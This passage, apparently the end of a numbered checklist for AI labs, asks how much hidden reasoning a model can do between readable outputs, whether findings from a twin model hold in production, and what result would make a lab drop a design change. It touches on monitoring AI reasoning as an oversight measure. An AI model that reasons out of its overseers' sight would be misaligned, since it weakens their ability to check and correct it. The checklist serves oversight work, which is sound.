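5. How much reasoning can the model do between readable outputs? Redwood Research suggests reporting depth as a multiple of that of a public model. A lab can also check whether ability without visible reasoning has risen more than overall ability would predict.
6. If the evidence comes from a twin, which findings have researchers confirmed in the current production model?
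7. What result would make the lab abandon the change, and who outside the lab can check it? The lab should decide this while the design is still a small prototype, because dropping it becomes more expensive with every larger training run.
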